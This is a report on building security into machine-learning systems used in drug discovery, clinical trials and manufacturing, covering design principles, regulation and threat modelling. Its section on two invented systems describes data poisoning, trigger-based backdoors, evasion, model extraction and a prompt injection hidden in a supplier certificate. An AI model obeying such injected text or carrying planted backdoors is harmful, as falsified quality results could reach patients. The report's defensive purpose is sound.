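# Cybersecurity by design for AI systems in drug development and manufacturing

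## What security by design means for machine learning in drug development and manufacturing

Security by design means making resistance to attack a requirement from a system's first specification onwards, and designing the system to meet it. The usual practice has long been to build a working system and add protections later. Computer scientists worked out the core principles for the shared computers of the 1970s, and national cyber security agencies now recommend the approach for all software, including artificial intelligence (AI).

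Drug companies use machine learning to choose molecules, plan clinical trials and run factories. Each of these systems contains at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from explicit rules. Engineers therefore cannot fully specify what the component will do, and they can learn little from reading its code. In the medicines industry, companies must also have records showing that a system affecting product quality or trial results is fit for its use. They must control every later change to it, including security fixes, so a protection left out at the start may be slow to add.

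### From design principles to national guidance

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is the standard early account of secure design. It sets out eight principles for controlling who can read or change stored information. The paper grew out of Saltzer's article from a year earlier on Multics, an early time-sharing system whose builders put unusual effort into security (Cryptosmith, *Security Design Principles*, 2012).

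A secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, its builders must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Ordinary use does little to reveal flaws, because people going about their work do not try improper routes. Nobody in 1975 knew how to build a large general-purpose system without flaws, and Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of these apply directly to machine-learning systems.

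Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access needed for its task. This limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen password, and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. For example, a contractor who labels training images needs permission to write labels, but not to replace the images or release a model to the factory.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes omissions easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, the person who needs it soon complains. If the system instead allows everything that no rule forbids, a forgotten rule leaves a gap that may go unnoticed for years.

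Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they were wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. In a machine-learning system, a scheduled job that retrains a model should pass the same check as a scientist who opens the training data.

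Of these principles, least privilege became a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive", according to *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012). Saltzer and Schroeder regarded a violation as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review that part of the design carefully. They did not present the principles as absolute rules.

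Government agencies shifted the emphasis from mechanisms to responsibility. American agencies and their international partners published joint guidance in April 2023 and expanded it that October. *Vulnerable by design*, the expanded version as published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, defines a product as secure by design if its makers built it to give reasonable protection against intruders gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. A product is secure by default if it resists common attacks as delivered, at no extra charge. The agencies objected to manufacturers shipping flawed products and leaving customers to install the repairs at their own expense. They applied their principles to AI models too, though they accepted that some practices might need modification.

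The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed in November 2023 with *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which was written for machine learning and covers design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. A European standard announced by the standards body ETSI (2026) adds the end of a system's life as a fifth phase. In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that secure by design must become standard practice, "not an aspiration", because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They also noted that patching delays are a particular risk for operational systems with long update cycles, a description that fits much pharmaceutical equipment.

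Most of this guidance addresses software manufacturers, but a drug company is often both a manufacturer and a customer. A company that buys an inspection machine and trains the learned component on its own images becomes what NCSC and CISA call a provider, the party that curates the data and develops, deploys and maintains the model. The two agencies want providers to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, who in this case include the operators on the filling line.

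### The pipeline and the models

In a machine-learning pipeline, staff first collect laboratory results, patient records, sensor readings or images. They clean the data, attach the labels that the model will learn to predict, and set some of the data aside for testing. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, until the model's outputs match the labels closely enough. The team then tests the model on the data set aside earlier and, if it passes, releases it for use.

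Security work continues after a model is released. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in GxP Environments*, Mintanciyan, Budihandojo and colleagues recommend logging the model's inputs and predictions, watching for a decline in performance, and defining in advance when to retrain. They also recommend a procedure for rolling back to an earlier version if a release fails, and version control for data and models as well as code.

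If a model is retrained on images from the factory floor, anyone who can alter those images can influence the next model without access to the training computers. For this reason, NCSC and CISA ask developers to check user feedback and continuous-learning data, "recognising that training data defines system behaviour".

The models in such pipelines differ in their inputs and in what depends on them. Property predictors estimate how a compound will behave, such as whether it will dissolve, bind to a target or be toxic. Molecule generators propose new compounds. One commercial example is AIDDISON, which MilliporeSigma launched in 2023. It searches more than 60 billion possible compounds for ones with drug-like properties and suggests routes for making them, according to Niazi (2025), in *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments*. The training data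 for both kinds of model may include years of a company's unpublished chemistry.

In clinical development, models that use trial data help select participants, predict who will drop out and monitor the trial's progress. They depend on patient records, so a leak harms patients as well as the company.

Manufacturing uses visual inspection models, which examine products for defects, and process monitoring models, which track sensor readings from equipment. Niazi describes a system at the drug maker GSK that estimates the quality of a vaccine ingredient from the settings of the process that makes it. The system can run offline as a simulator, or online to monitor and control the process. An attacker who corrupts the simulator misleads an engineer, who may notice, but corrupting the online version may change the product. Such online systems are part of operational technology, the computers and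 networks that control physical equipment.

Language-model assistants search documents, summarise them and draft text. According to Niazi, Pfizer's scientists have reported that one such platform could save up to 16,000 hours a year in searching and data extraction. These assistants read material from many sources, and some can also take actions such as changing a file or sending a message. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its partners advise organisations to use AI systems that act for their users only for low-risk tasks, and to strictly control those systems' privileges. This advice applies the 1975 principle of least privilege to a new kind of program.

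### GxP and the validated state

GxP is the collective name for the "good practice" rules that govern medicines. The x stands for the activity, as in good manufacturing practice (GMP) for production and good clinical practice (GCP) for trials. Regulators apply these rules to computer systems as well as to people and premises.

A system is in a validated state when a company has shown, with records, that the system is fit for its intended use and has since changed it only through change control. In this procedure, staff assess, approve and record a proposed change, and retest the system where necessary. A system with an unrecorded change is no longer in a validated state, even if the change improved it.

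A model that keeps learning is hard to fit into this arrangement because it keeps changing. Niazi reports that regulators have favoured a "locked" model, whose weights stay fixed after validation, together with a plan agreed in advance for any updates. Locking helps security somewhat, because a company that knows exactly which weights it approved can detect a substitution by comparing files. But a locked model also keeps any weakness it had when it was approved, and every correction has to go through change control.

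Validation also differs from security testing. It establishes that a system does its job under the conditions the company expects, whereas an attacker looks for conditions that nobody expected. A model can pass every validation test and still contain a weakness because, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, normal use does not reveal security flaws.

GxP does not apply to every model. Mintanciyan and colleagues consider drug design outside the scope of regulation, but they recommend following the same policies and procedures there as good business practice. Much of what a company must prove about a model depends on its context of use, meaning the model's specific role and the decision its output informs.

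### Two example systems and the main attacks on them

Two invented systems illustrate the attacks. System A inspects filled vials on a production line and accepts or rejects 300 of them a minute. Its developers trained it on 200,000 images, of which 4,000 showed defects. It works under GMP, and nobody can check each of its decisions at that speed. A wrong decision either sends a cracked or contaminated vial towards a patient or throws away good medicine.

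System B predicts whether a compound will damage the liver, and chemists use its predictions to decide which compounds to pursue. Its developers trained it on 50,000 compounds, of which 10,000 came from a partner company. It controls no machinery, and its errors take longer to do harm. They may lead a team to drop a good candidate or spend months on a bad one. Unlike System A, System B also holds data that belongs to another company.

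Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. Someone with access to System A's labels could mark images of cracked vials as acceptable, and training on those labels would push the model towards accepting cracked vials.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. System A might inspect vials correctly unless the cap has a small mark, in which case it accepts even a defective vial. Ordinary test images would not contain the mark, so the model's test scores would look normal. Poisoned training data is one way to plant a backdoor.

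In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such inputs as subtly modified while appearing normal to human observers. In System A, an intruder on the factory network might alter images on their way from the camera to the model.

Membership inference means working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. A competitor who suspected that the partner company was working on a certain compound might query System B and look for signs, such as unusual confidence, that the compound was in the training data. If a model was trained on trial data, the record could be a patient's.

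In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and trains an imitation on its answers. Someone allowed to submit compounds to System B could collect enough predictions to do this without stealing the weights.

Language-model assistants are also vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker places text in material the assistant reads, and the assistant follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a supplier's certificate could contain a hidden instruction to report that all results were within limits.

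Conventional access control does not stop several of these attacks. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and denial of its use, and their principles regulate who may do what. Poisoning fits this scheme when the attacker has no right to change the data. In model extraction, however, the user may have permission to make every query. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that people might discern information "by statistical tests" without direct access to the underlying data, but left the subject to other researchers. This problem is central for learned components, and a design that only controls permissions will not address it.

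### Whether early security is cheaper

Advocates of security by design usually also make an economic argument. NCSC and CISA write that following the principles will prevent costly redesigns later, and the 2023 joint guidance predicts lower maintenance and patching costs in the long term. Neither passage gives a figure. In the drug industry, Siwar El Assad, security chief at Quant Health, argues in pharmaphorum's *Why security-first design is the fix to stalling AI pilot tools* that projects fail to grow because companies "test now, secure later". El Assad gives no source for the main statistic, that only 30% of healthcare AI pilots reach full production, and the figure does not separate security from the many other reasons pilots fail.

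Such statements rest on an older belief about software in general, that a fault costs more to repair the later a team finds it. The engineer Barry Boehm reported the effect in 1976 and gave it its best-known form in his 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, using data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) qualified the claim. It says that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than during requirements and design, but puts the ratio closer to five for small, noncritical systems. It adds that good architecture reduces the ratio even in large critical systems, by confining most repairs to small modules.

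Some commonly cited figures have weaker sources. In one popular set of ratios, a repair costs 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Writers often credit these ratios to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", but Bossavit, in the online note *Rubric*, traced them to course notes from 1981. The institute was an internal training programme at IBM, and any project data behind the ratios would date from 1981 or earlier.

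*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested the belief on newer data from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014. Developers on these projects had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect entered the software and was removed. The paper compared repair times for defects that entered in the same phase but were removed in different ones. Defects already present before development took a median of 10 minutes to resolve at design inspection and 11 minutes in system testing. For faults in requirements, the median rose from 13 minutes at the first review to 33 in integration testing, but repair times varied so widely that the difference was not statistically significant. The only statistically significant increase was for planning errors, which took 8 minutes to resolve at requirements review and 24 in unit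 testing.

The result undermines the hundredfold ratio as a general law, but it applies poorly to validated pharmaceutical systems. All 171 projects used the same development method, which aims to remove risks early, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. Most projects were small, with a median length of about two months. The data ended before delivery and did not account for the severity of defects. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may persist in high-assurance software and in systems with complex architectures. Their measurements largely exclude the cost of a security flaw in a released GxP system, which includes change control, retesting and possibly an investigation of product already made, as well as the developer's repair time.

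Boehm and Basili make a more modest economic case for dependable software in general, not for security specifically. Using a cost model fitted to 161 projects, they estimated that highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to develop but less to maintain. Over a typical life in which maintenance takes 70% of the budget, the two effects roughly cancel out, so the saving comes from avoiding failures. For a system such as commercial billing, where failures cost about as much as building and maintaining the software, they estimated that the low-dependability version costs roughly three times as much to own as the high-dependability one. A drug company could reason about security in the same way, but it would have to estimate its own losses from an attack rather than cite a hundredfold ratio in its budget request.

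### Faults that enter during training

Machine learning gives a separate reason to address security early, one that does not depend on the old cost curves. A programmer can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by changing the lines responsible, but a fault introduced during training lies in the model's weights, where there is no corresponding line to change. Zhang and colleagues conclude from research on attacks that introduce such faults that patching after deployment is inadequate and that protection has to cover the whole pipeline. They tested their framework on a pedestrian detection system, so applying their conclusion to medicines is an extrapolation, though the mechanism is the same.

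Suppose someone relabels 400 of System A's defect images, all showing fine cracks, as acceptable. These are a tenth of the defect examples but 0.2% of the training set. If the company discovers the change before training, a technician corrects 400 labels. If it discovers the change a year after release, staff have to find the altered images, correct them, retrain the model, validate it again and take it through change control. Meanwhile, they must decide whether to stop the line or return to human inspection. They must also investigate which defective vials the old model passed while inspecting 18,000 vials an hour.

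A similar problem could arise in System B without an attacker. If the partner company withdrew its 10,000 compounds, deleting them from the database would not change the model's weights. The straightforward remedy would be to train a new model on the remaining 40,000, although researchers have looked for ways to remove data from a trained model.

The argument applies only to some faults. If System B answers queries from people who should have no access to it, an administrator can block their access in minutes without changing the weights. A company can also add a limit on queries, or a second check on System A's decisions, long after training, subject to change control. Early effort is therefore most useful when it protects the data, the labels and any outside model the company starts from, because training builds their effects into the weights.

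It is also useful to record provenance, which is the origin of data or a model and everything done to it since, because nobody can reconstruct those records later. If System A's developers recorded who assigned each label and when, an investigator could search for the 400 changes by account and date. Without that record, staff would have to recheck all 196,400 images now marked acceptable, and they still would not know who altered the labels.

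## What regulators and standards require, and how to turn it into system requirements

Some of the early protections for data and labels already have a basis in medicines rules, while others are based on drafts or voluntary security standards. A project team needs to know the basis for each protection before it writes its requirements, because an inspector can hold a company to a rule in force, but the wording of a draft may still change.

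### Rules and guidance in use in December 2026

In the United States, companies must follow 21 CFR Part 11, the regulation on electronic records and signatures that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997. It applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require companies to keep. Companies must validate the systems that hold these records, including their ability to detect altered records. They must also limit access to authorised people and keep audit trails, which are automatic, time-stamped logs of who changed what. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing some of these provisions, including those on validation and audit trails, but it did not change the underlying record-keeping rules. For System A, the invented vial inspector, Part 11 covers the inspection results in a batch record but has no provisions specific to training images or weights.

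The nearest European equivalent is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), on computerised systems in manufacturing. It gives guidance on interpreting the GMP principles in EU directives, so the directives are legally binding and the annex describes what inspectors expect to find. Under its four-paragraph security clause, companies should restrict access to authorised people, match the controls to how critical the system is, record every grant or withdrawal of access, and record who enters, changes or deletes data. Two provisions elsewhere in the annex matter more to a designer. User requirements should be based on a documented risk assessment and remain traceable throughout the system's life, and critical systems need an up-to-date description of their data flows, interfaces and security measures.

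*Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026) sets out ten principles for AI that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA agreed in January 2026. They cover the whole life of a medicine, from laboratory studies to manufacturing. The agencies present them as a foundation for later good practice, and they have no legal force of their own. Cybersecurity appears once, in principle 3, which lists the kinds of standards AI should meet but doesn't specify any particular standard, so each company has to choose. Principle 6 is more useful for security because it calls for detailed, verifiable records of where data came from and how it was processed.

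### The drafts of 2025

In July 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on a new version of *Annex 11* and on an additional annex about AI, *Annex 22*. EMA's inspectors had drafted both with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside the EU.

Neither the revised Annex 11 nor the new Annex 22 is final. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the draft of Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA said in February 2026 that it expected a final document by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending final texts of both annexes to the Commission. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication of Annex 22 later, in early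 2027. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described both annexes as works in progress. The 2011 text of Annex 11 remains in use until the Commission publishes the new version.

The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers models whose output supports a regulatory decision about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not drug discovery. A company following it would take seven steps: define the question, define the model's context of use, assess the risk, plan how to show that the model is credible, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate. Risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. One of the FDA's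 examples, an image-based model that checks the fill level of every vial, resembles System A.

None of the seven steps is a security assessment, although a company could include an attack as a possible cause of wrong model output. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) still described the document as a draft in August 2026.

### When the EU AI Act would apply

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is far more specific about attacks than any of the medicines texts. Where appropriate, high-risk AI systems must include measures against manipulated training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. These duties do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into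 Force*, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment. The later date is for AI in products, including many medical devices, that need outside assessment under certain EU product safety laws.

Medicines law is not among those product safety laws, so System A is not high-risk merely because it inspects medicines. Its owner should still check whether the model counts as a safety component of the machine it is part of. System B, the hypothetical liver toxicity predictor, falls outside the Act if the company developed it and uses it solely for scientific research and development. A drug company's software for recruiting staff would have to meet Article 15 from December 2027, and patient-selection software that qualifies as a medical device may have to do so from August 2028. In both cases the duty falls mainly on the system's provider, which may be a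 supplier.

The industry shares this reading, which favours it. Cuatrecasas' *EFPIA statement on the use of AI* reports that EFPIA, the European federation of drug companies, supports the research exemption and argues that most uses of AI in medicines development are not high-risk. Regulators had not finished their own analysis in June 2026, when the EMA group asked Commission staff to explain what the Omnibus meant for medicines.

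Differing definitions of "high risk" add to the confusion. RAPS's *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML* reports that EMA replaced the phrase in its own paper on AI with "high patient risk" and "high regulatory impact" because the Act defines it differently. A model can therefore seriously concern a medicines inspector without being high-risk under the Act, and System A is probably an example.

### Draft Annex 22 and the dispute over language models

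Draft Annex 22 applies to models in critical manufacturing uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must be static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs). System A qualifies if its developers freeze the weights and the surrounding software adds no randomness. Under the draft, companies should not use continuously learning models, probabilistic models, generative AI or large language models in critical applications. They may use a language model for other work, such as drafting a training document, if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that its output is suitable.

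The draft gives little explanation for the exclusion. ISPE's *Innovation and Regulation*, an article on the Danish Medicines Agency's views, gives two reasons: language models produce false information in confident wording, and their training leads them to produce an answer when they should indicate uncertainty. The agency's view matters because one of its officials is rapporteur of the group drafting the annex.

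These reasons differ from the one implied by the draft's scope, which excludes language models because it requires static and deterministic behaviour. A company could run a language model on its own computers with frozen weights and set it to always choose the most probable next word. That would make tests more repeatable by removing most of the variation between runs, but the model could still give the same false answer every time.

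Drapeau explains the difficulty better by checking which of the draft's other controls a language model could meet. A company that buys a model trained on much of the web cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data. The model's explanation of an answer is itself generated text and may not reflect how the model reached that answer. The probabilities the model assigns to words do not measure whether a statement is true, so they cannot reliably trigger the "undecided" result that the draft recommends for doubtful cases. A supplier that hosts the model may change it without the manufacturer noticing. This is also a security problem, because the manufacturer cannot detect unauthorised changes to weights it never sees.

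Industry does not generally deny these problems, but argues that regulators should judge each use by its risk. Drapeau points out that drug companies already validate inherently variable biological assays and manage variable human performance by training and monitoring staff and naming who is responsible. EFPIA wants companies to rely on existing EU medicines rules when they apply AI, and has asked for clarity about EMA's risk-based approach. *LFF’s Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, from the Finnish life science consortium LifeFactFuture, objects to blanket bans and warns that Europe would lose ground to regions such as the United States. This competitive argument is weaker than it looks, because a factory that exports to the EU has to follow EU GMP wherever it is.

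American regulators have not proposed a similar exclusion, but they do enforce human responsibility. According to Drapeau, the FDA sent a warning letter in April 2026 to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA relied on an existing rule about that unit's duties and did not need a new one for AI.

EMA has begun to reconsider its exclusion of generative AI, though the exclusion remains the published draft position. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) announced a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. The agency said that consultation responses suggested support for allowing generative AI, and that it wanted evidence about guardrails, the controls that prevent or contain a model's errors. It asked whether guardrails stay effective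 when the underlying model changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight is sufficient. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations.

Much of the case for a risk-based rule depends on human review, which can already replace some testing under the draft. If a company tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's performance as it would in any manual process, and it may have to review every output.

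Sachin Bhandari, a consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a case that shows the limits of this arrangement. A client's AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing deviations, and the quality team approved each rating. A later review by site found that the tool had rated every deviation at one packaging site medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile". Each rating had looked plausible on its own. Nobody attacked this tool, but an attacker who slightly biased a model would benefit from the same weakness in case-by-case review.

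### What the drafts leave out

Under draft Annex 22, if a company sets test data aside from a larger pool, the people who develop the model must never have had access to it, and the system storing it must log every access and change. These controls help prevent inflated test scores, since a model does better on examples it has already seen. The draft has no equivalent control for training data, even though the model's weights come from it. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* lists the quality of training data among the annex's points of emphasis, but the draft's detailed clauses on selecting, labelling and excluding data all concern the test set.

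The draft doesn't mention attacks on models either. The closest provision requires effective measures to detect unauthorised changes to a model after testing. Those measures would detect if someone swapped System A's weights on the factory computer, but not if someone had relabelled the 400 fine-crack images before training.

The rules on testing would help in that case, depending on how the company applied them. Suppose the test set has 400 defective vials, 40 of them with fine cracks, and the corrupted model misses half of those 40. The 20 missed vials are only 5% of all the defective vials, which a lenient acceptance limit might allow, but they are 50% of the fine-crack group. The draft calls for dividing the data into subgroups where applicable, and gives types and severity of defects as an example. A careful company would therefore probably notice the problem, although neither calculation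 would reveal a backdoor.

Draft Annex 11 has 20 clauses on conventional security, where the 2011 version has four. It tells companies to include security in a system's requirements and to assess how vulnerable their data is to "deliberate or indeliberate alteration, deletion or loss". That wording is broad enough to cover relabelled training images. But it helps only if the company treats its training data store as a system used in GMP activities, and a data science team working on a research server might not.

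EMA asked the workshop's experts whether Annex 22 should address tampering and unauthorised access, or whether Annex 11 already covers them sufficiently. The draft agenda put cybersecurity and outsourcing together in the last slot, with 25 minutes for the presentation and 20 for questions.

### Security standards that name the attacks

General AI security standards fill much of this gap, although none of them deals with the validated state. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current version of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a model like System A, the goals are to make it unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, or extract private information. The capabilities include query access and control of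 training data, labels, inputs, source code or the model. A team can use that list to identify who has each capability. For example, a labelling contractor controls labels, and an intruder on the factory network may control inputs. The taxonomy supplies definitions and known countermeasures, but a team must still write its own requirements.

The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA recommend computing cryptographic hashes of model files and datasets as soon as training ends. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and in practice even a small change to the file produces a different value. The company can therefore compare hashes to check whether a file is still the one it approved.

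ETSI EN 304 223 is the best source of wording for a specification. Version 2.1.1, dated December 2025, sets out 13 principles, each with detailed provisions, and assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians. The principles include protecting assets such as training data, securing the supply chain, documenting data and models, testing, and monitoring behaviour in use. Like the NIST and NCSC documents, the standard is voluntary, but a drug company can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

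NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and planned another public draft for 2026, so a team that uses the profile should record which version it consulted. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the part on securing AI systems applies directly to System A's design.

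### Five security requirements for System A

A requirement such as "the model shall be secure" is useless in validation because no test could show that the system had failed it. A testable requirement states what to protect, what might happen to it and how the system must respond. Under draft Annex 11, a test counts towards validation only if it traces to a requirement or specification.

The table gives five such requirements. Because the drafts may change, each requirement is based on the 2011 Annex 11 as well as a more specific source. Draft clause numbers refer to the July 2025 versions.

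| Requirement | Sources | Test and pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data.** Training starts only if every image and label matches the approved dataset. A log records who changed what. | European Commission, 2011 Annex 11, clause 12.4; PIC/S, draft Annex 11, clause 4.5; NCSC and CISA on dataset hashes | Using a valid labelling account, change one label after approval and start training. Training stops, and the log shows the account, the time and both labels. |
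| **Weights.** The inspection computer loads only the approved weights, and checks them at every start and after every restore. | European Commission, 2011 Annex 11, clause 10; PIC/S, draft Annex 22, clause 10.2; NCSC and CISA on model hashes | Change one byte in a copy of the weights file and restart. The computer refuses the file and raises an alarm, and the line accepts no vials. |
| **Images.** The model uses only new, unaltered images from the line's own cameras. | European Commission, 2011 Annex 11, clause 5; NIST on evasion | On an isolated copy of the system, insert 100 altered and 100 replayed images between camera and model. None leads to an accepted vial. |
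| **Irrelevant marks.** A mark with no bearing on quality does not make the model accept a defective vial. | European Commission, 2011 Annex 11, clause 4.7; PIC/S, draft Annex 22, clause 8.2; NIST on backdoors | For each mark on an agreed list, present 299 defective vials that carry it. The model rejects all of them. |
| **Check before each batch.** Operators run a set of known defective vials, and the line cannot start if the model accepts any. | European Commission, 2011 Annex 11, clause 11; PIC/S, draft Annex 22, clause 10.3; ETSI on monitoring | On an isolated copy, install a model trained with the 400 false labels. The check prevents the batch from starting. |

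The training data test uses a valid account because a dishonest labeller, or someone using a labeller's stolen password, would pass every access check. The system must therefore detect the change to the data. The requirement does not cover labels that were already false when the company approved the dataset, so people have to check a sample of the approved labels independently.

The image requirement affects the choice of equipment. At 300 vials a minute, the system has 200 milliseconds to authenticate and inspect each vial's image, and some cameras cannot sign their images. Writing the requirement before buying cameras lets a team compare products and reduces the risk of having to replace cameras on a validated line. Irrelevant marks need a separate requirement, because signing an image does not protect against misleading marks on the vial itself.

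If the model missed 1% of defective vials carrying a certain mark, its chance of missing none in *n* independent trials would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. Catching all 299 vials therefore gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1%, provided the test vials are representative of real defects.

The company would still have to decide whether a 1% miss rate is low enough. If one vial in 1,000 were defective, System A would see 18 defective vials an hour and, at that rate, miss one about every five and a half hours. To support a limit of 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 vials for each mark. Draft Annex 22 would have the company set a limit at least as strict as the performance of the process being replaced, but Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process. Using more vials would also not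 test for marks that nobody has thought of.

The same arithmetic determines how many vials the check before each batch needs. If a model misses half of all fine cracks, ten vials with fine cracks have a 99.9% chance of exposing it. If it misses only one in ten, the chance falls to 65%, and the company would need 29 vials to reach 95%. It would need a similar number for every other type of defect that an attacker might want to hide. Someone outside the team that trains the model should keep these vials, because a developer who knew which ones the operators use could train a corrupted model to reject them and pass the check.

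## How to build a threat model before training starts

Each security requirement for System A addressed a particular attack, such as false labels or swapped weights. A team finds such attacks by building a threat model, a structured account of what in a system is worth attacking, who might attack it, by what routes, and what will stop them. The work is mostly drawing and discussion, and the team should finish it before training starts.

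The procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the model's context of use.
2. List the assets, meaning whatever an attacker might want to steal, change or stop.
3. Draw how data flows between them.
4. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that the company trusts to different degrees.
5. Name the likely adversaries and the access each already has.
6. List the threats at each boundary.
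7. Rank the threats.
8. Give each threat a control, an owner and the latest pipeline stage at which the company can still add the control.

### A data-flow diagram for System A

In System A's context of use, the model alone decides whether each filled vial goes to packaging or the reject bin.

The system's obvious assets are the training images, their labels and the model's weights. The team should also list the rejection threshold, the score at which the model rejects a vial, because changing that one number could do as much damage as replacing the model. Other assets are the starting model the company bought from the machine's supplier, the inspection records, and the line's ability to run.

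A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and the flows between them. In System A's diagram, the external entities are a labelling contractor and the machine's supplier. Cameras on the line send images to an archive. The contractor views them there and writes labels to a label store. A training process combines the images, the labels and the supplier's starting model, and writes weights to a model store. After testing, a release process copies the weights to the inspection computer on the factory network. During production, the cameras send images to that computer, which sends a signal to the reject gate and a result to the batch record.

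Two further flows are easy to forget. The supplier's engineers connect remotely to maintain the inspection computer, and images from the line return to the archive, where they may help train the next model.

The diagram has six trust boundaries. Two are where the contractor's labels and the supplier's starting model enter the company. A third lies between the research network and the factory network. The supplier's remote connection crosses a fourth. The last two are inside the factory, between the cameras and the inspection computer and between that computer and the gate. A message from the factory network isn't necessarily trustworthy, because an intruder who reaches the network can send messages as easily as a camera can.

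The adversaries differ in what they want and what they can already reach. Extortion groups want payment, and can stop production or threaten to publish stolen files to get it. Competitors want research, so they are more interested in System B than in a vial inspector. A state might want either the research or the ability to disrupt a country's medicine supply. Insiders, such as a labeller or an automation engineer, already have valid accounts. A compromised supplier may intend no harm, but attackers can use its updates and maintenance connections to get past the company's defences.

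### STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, takes its name from six categories of threat. Spoofing means posing as another person or device, as when a laptop on the factory network poses as a camera. Tampering means changing data or code without permission. Repudiation means denying an action when no reliable record can prove it, as a labeller could deny changing 400 labels if the whole team shared one account. Information disclosure means leaking information. Denial of service means stopping a system from working. Elevation of privilege means gaining more power than the system's owner intended, as when a maintenance account can also change the rejection threshold.

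For each element of the diagram, the team considers the threat categories that apply, including information disclosure for a data store. This works well for finding ordinary omissions, such as a connection that accepts commands from anyone or a missing log.

STRIDE is less helpful with attacks that break no permission, such as model extraction. An experienced analyst would record model extraction as information disclosure, but the category's name would not suggest the attack to a beginner. Analysts using STRIDE also miss threats in ordinary software. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Scandariato and colleagues found STRIDE relatively time-consuming and prone to omissions.

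To identify attacks on the learned component, a team can use ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE also publishes ATT&CK, a similar catalogue for conventional computer networks. Both catalogues follow an attack from its preparation to its effects. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers can prepare by searching a victim's published research for information about its models. This matters for drug companies because their scientists publish. For each learned component in the diagram, the team can consider which of its adversaries could carry out each attack in ATLAS.

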